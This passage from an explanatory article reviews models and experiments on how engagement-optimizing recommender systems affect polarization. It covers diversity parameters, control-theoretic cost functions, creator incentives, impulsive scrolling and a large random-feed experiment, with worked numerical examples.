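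Suppose Anna starts at 0.6 and Ben at 0.4, and α is 0.2. If ε is also 0.2, the posts Anna sees have an average stance of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the posts Ben sees have an average of 0.1. The table uses these averages instead of random draws.

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Matching posts only* | | | | |
| Anna | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Ben | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
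| Gap | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| *With some diversity* | | | | |
| Anna | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Ben | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Gap | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

When the feed contains only matching posts, Anna ends up at 1 and Ben at 0. When a fifth of the feed is replaced with random posts, they settle around 0.9 and 0.1, so the gap shrinks by only a fifth. In general, if a share ε of the feed is random, the gap settles at about 1 − ε.

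De Pasquale and colleagues simulated 100 people over 30 steps, 200 times for each value of ε. Half the people started just above 0.5 and half just below. As ε rose, polarization and engagement both fell. They conclude that designers must find a "sweet spot" between the two.

The fall in engagement follows from its definition as x × r. In the long run, diversity reduces Anna's engagement from 1 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. But Ben, at 0, has no engagement even with a perfectly matching post, because 0 × 0 = 0. If opinions ran from −1 to 1 instead, Ben would count as much as Anna, and the same diversity would reduce their average engagement by 36% instead of 18%. The simulated curve therefore illustrates the direction of the trade-off, but not its size on a real platform.

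Random posts are also a crude way to add diversity, since many will bore the reader whatever their politics. De Pasquale and colleagues prefer to require a minimum exposure to each viewpoint and then choose the most relevant posts that satisfy it. For example, a left-wing cyclist might see a conservative columnist's article about bike lanes, which would reduce engagement less than a random post would.

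### Several goals in one cost

*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) models a single reader who prefers news that confirms their opinion, and a news aggregator that maximises clicks. Two newer papers by Mariano and Frasca (2026) extend this to many connected people with opinions on several topics: *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* and *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*. In both, the recommender minimises a cost function summed over an unlimited future. The table gives each term of that function for one person with opinion x and recommendation u, on a scale centred on zero.

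| Term | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | −w_E × x × u | Rewards recommendations that agree with the person |
| Polarization | w_P × x² | Penalises opinions far from zero |
| Deviation | w_D × (x − x₀)² | Penalises moving people from x₀, the opinion they would hold without recommendations |
| Exposure | w_X × u² | Penalises strong recommendations |
| Neighbours | w_F × (u − u′)² | Penalises a recommendation that differs from a friend's, u′ |
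| Mismatch | w_C × (u − x)² | Penalises recommendations far from the person's current opinion |

Only the later paper includes a mismatch term. The square in this term expands to u² − 2ux + x², so part of it further rewards agreement, which discourages the opposing views that the diversity parameter ε is meant to add.

Too large a weight on engagement can defeat the other goals. To see why, leave out the neighbour and mismatch terms and set x₀ to zero. The recommendation with the lowest cost at any moment is then u = w_E × x / (2 × w_X), and the cost is

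(w_P + w_D − w_E² / (4 × w_X)) × x².

Suppose w_P + w_D = 1 and w_X = 1. If the engagement weight is below 2, the cost is lowest for neutral opinions. If it is above 2, the cost keeps falling as opinions become more extreme. For example, the cost is 0.75x² at a weight of 1 and −1.25x² at a weight of 3.

Mariano and Frasca use "pathological" for the failures that can occur beyond such a limit. In one example, a best policy exists, but opinions grow without bound under it. In another, policies can come ever closer to the lowest possible cost, but none reaches it. The cost may also not depend on some opinions, so the best policy does nothing to stop them from growing. People's inner beliefs cause further problems because they pull constantly on opinions. A constant adjustment to the recommendations cannot always account for that pull, and even when it can, opinions may still grow without bound.

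Crossing the limit doesn't always lead to failure, because friends and inner beliefs also restrain opinions. A real person's rating of a party also can't go below 0 or above 100, so in practice "without bound" would mean that people end up at the ends of the scale. The condition is useful as a warning that a small penalty for polarization may not be enough. To calculate its own limit from the condition, a company would first have to measure how its users influence one another, which Mariano and Frasca assume is known.

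### Friends and creators who adapt

*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) adds creators whose opinions drift towards those of their audience. The recommender averages a user's opinion with those of everyone who influences the user through at most d links in the social network, then offers the five creators closest to that average. If a user at 0.8 has friends at 0.4 and 0.6, the average is 0.8 when d is 0 and 0.6 when d is 1.

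In simulations with 600 users and 50 creators, d = 0 produced distinct clusters of users around creators. Setting d = 6 reduced clustering but left users much less satisfied. At d = 3, clustering was far lower than at d = 0, and satisfaction remained high. Schüepp and colleagues also compared d = 0 and d = 3 on a real network of 4,039 Facebook users, though with invented opinions.

The clustering measure compares a user's distance from others in the same cluster with their distance to the nearest other cluster. Because it is a ratio, it shows how distinct the clusters are but not how far apart they are. It would stay the same if every opinion moved nine-tenths of the way to zero.

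In this model, users are more satisfied the closer a creator's opinion is to their own. Anna, at 0.6, would be most satisfied by a post at 0.6, which would leave her opinion unchanged. The product x × r also rewards agreement, but it is highest for a post at 1, which pulls her to the extreme. The simplest model therefore polarizes people partly because it assumes that mild supporters most enjoy extreme posts.

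### Effects that a single ranking decision ignores

A weighted sum that scores each post separately can include a penalty for divisiveness, but it usually leaves out how the post will affect the reader's later behaviour and what creators publish in the future. A long-run objective can include both of these effects.

De Pasquale and colleagues give an example with 210 users and creators who tend to leave if they get less than about 10% of all recommendations. Creator 1 is valued at 0.9 by two groups of 100 users each, and Creator 2 is valued at 0.9 by a third group of 10. Showing everyone their favourite gives a total value of 210 × 0.9 = 189, but Creator 2 gets less than 5% of recommendations and leaves. The third group is left with Creator 1, whom it values at 0.2, and the total falls to 182.

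If the 10% is a firm threshold, the platform can keep Creator 2 by also showing this creator to 11 people in one of the large groups, who value Creator 2 at 0.4. The immediate total falls by 11 × 0.5 = 5.5, to 183.5, but this is still higher than the total would be after Creator 2 left. A ranker that judged each recommendation separately would reject the change. Losing Creator 2 would matter more for polarization if no one else offered a particular viewpoint.

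Creators can change their work instead of leaving. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who choose how much to invest in quality and how much in tricks such as misleading headlines. Ranking by engagement produces the most engagement if the available content is fixed, but it can produce less engagement than ranking by quality once creators respond.

However, planning ahead makes a recommender more moderate only if its objective penalizes polarization. If engagement is x × r, Anna generates more engagement at 1 than at 0.6, so a recommender that planned years ahead for engagement alone would gain even more by moving her to the extreme.

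### When people engage with what angers them

All these opinion models treat engagement as a form of agreement. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, since people sometimes engage with posts they find offensive or enraging. Posts about political opponents spread widely, and people reply to posts that conflict with their values. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that hiding toxic posts reduced the time people spent on their feeds. They then ran a survey experiment to find out why, and it suggested that toxicity makes people curious.

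If anger can drive engagement, the diversity parameter may have the opposite effect. Opposing posts could draw more replies, so a ranker that rewards replies would add them even with no weight on diversity. These posts might also fail to moderate opinions. The update rule assumes that every post moves the reader towards its stance, so a post at 0 moves Anna from 0.6 to 0.48. If the post insults her side and she moves away by the same amount, she ends up at 0.72. Showing more such posts would then increase both engagement and polarization.

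*Spiral of Silence* (2025) models a related effect on creators, in which hostile reactions discourage them from posting. In an extension, toxic users enjoy provoking such reactions, which increases the amount of toxic content.

### Inconsistent preferences

People may also keep scrolling through posts they neither agree with nor value. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user as having an impulsive part and a thoughtful part. The thoughtful part decides whether to open the app and enjoys a certain number of posts. After that it wants to leave, but the impulsive part may keep scrolling.

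Let v be the average value of a post while the user still enjoys the session, and W the value of doing something else with the time. After each post, the user remains interested with probability q. The impulsive part goes on to another post with probability p. The averages for a visit are

length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p).

The first part of each formula covers the posts the user wanted, and the second covers the posts they saw after they had seen enough. If the expected benefit is negative, the user doesn't open the app. The table uses v = 1.5 and W = 1.

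| Feed | q | p | Posts per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| More tempting | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| As tempting as the user will tolerate | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Too tempting | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

A company that records only the length of visits can't distinguish the two feeds with six posts, although one makes the user better off than the original feed and the other worse off. If the company keeps making the feed more tempting, visits grow longer until the user suddenly quits. The most engaging feed is the one just before that point, where the user gains nothing from visiting.

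In the agreement models, more diversity always lowers engagement. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, if hostile posts are tempting but not valued, removing some shortens each visit but makes the user better off, and it may keep a user who was about to quit. That would fit the platform tests in which an early loss of watch time later disappeared. The model does not cover politics, though, so treating hostile posts this way is an added assumption. It also assumes that users correctly predict their own overuse, and users who underestimated it might keep coming back to a feed that made them worse off.

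Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company means well and misreads its data. *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) instead assumes that it maximises profit. A platform funded by advertising can gain from harmful content that keeps people there longer. In this model, harmful content reduces what users will pay, so a subscription platform has no such incentive unless people join mainly because others have. *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) adds a competing platform and finds that campaigns to make users aware of harmful content can help everyone but may also increase the dominant platform's market share.

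### Which numbers come from data

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, measured people's behaviour before simulating a ranker. They showed 432 Americans lists of ten articles about the same event, in random order, and asked them to click on one. Each position in the list drew 9% more clicks than the one below it, so the top article was about 2.2 times as likely to be clicked as the tenth. People, including centrists, favoured articles from their own political position. After reading, about half of the people with strong views said they would like or share the article, compared with 30–40% of the others.

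The ranker's settings are modeling choices. In the strongest version, a click alone adds 1 point, and a click followed by a like or share adds 101. A click from someone with strong views, who likes or shares half of what they read, therefore adds 51 points on average, compared with 36 for someone who does so 35% of the time. This gives people with strong views about 40% more influence over the ranking per click.

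D'Ignazi and colleagues then let the choices of 1,534 new participants update the rankings. One ranking counted only clicks and was the same for everyone. The other gave the large bonus for likes and shares, and ordered articles separately for left, centre and right. With the second ranking, people on the left and right clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side, and 15–20% less often on centrist ones. The model's predictions correlated at 0.88 with the results across topics and rankings.

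In this model, people's reading can become more divided even though their opinions never change. The experiment tested the bonus and the separate rankings only together, though in simulations the separate rankings mattered more. The experiment also can't show a trade-off with clicks, because everyone had to click on exactly one article per list.

*Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?* (2023) also uses data on real behaviour, calibrating parts of its model on 500 million political tweets before comparing four recommenders. The other models rely much more on parameter values that the modellers chose.

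| Model | Estimated from data | Chosen by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| De Pasquale and colleagues | Nothing | Influence of a post, starting opinions, amount of diversity |
| Mariano and Frasca | Nothing | Weights, social network, inner beliefs |
| Schüepp and colleagues | One social network | Opinions, creators, strength of influence |
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Nothing | Value of posts, user's interest and temptation |
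| D'Ignazi and colleagues | Readers' positions, clicks, likes and shares | Bonus for likes and shares, degree of personalization |

The most important missing number is α. If α is 0.2, three posts move Anna from 0.6 to 0.8. People can see a hundred posts a day, yet weeks of X's ranked feed moved political attitudes only slightly in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. Either a single post has a tiny effect, or other influences keep opinions stable.

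### A test with random posts

An experiment in India comes close to setting ε to 1. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports the results of replacing the personalised feeds of two million users of a TikTok-like platform with random posts, while six million users kept their usual feeds. Over a month, time on the platform fell by 35% and the number of posts viewed by 14%. Users saw 27% fewer toxic posts, defined as political posts that attacked or threatened minorities, mainly Muslims.

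The loss of engagement fits the models, but the change in opinions they predict did not appear. Under the update rule, random posts should pull everyone towards the middle. Yet a survey precise enough to rule out a change of five percentage points found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups. Users also became 18% more likely to share a toxic post once they had seen one, which suggests they sought out what the ranker no longer supplied. Kalra estimates that a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces sharing of them by only 0.16%, assuming each user's behaviour and feed had reached equilibrium before the experiment.

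A month may be too short for attitudes to change, and most of the random posts had nothing to do with politics. Still, the result is a reason to doubt models in which a few recommendations transform a person's views. Random posts increased exposure for users who had previously seen the least toxic content, from 10 toxic posts in a month to 13. Kalra's simulations suggest that mixing random and personalised posts would reduce the spread of toxic content with less risk of losing users.
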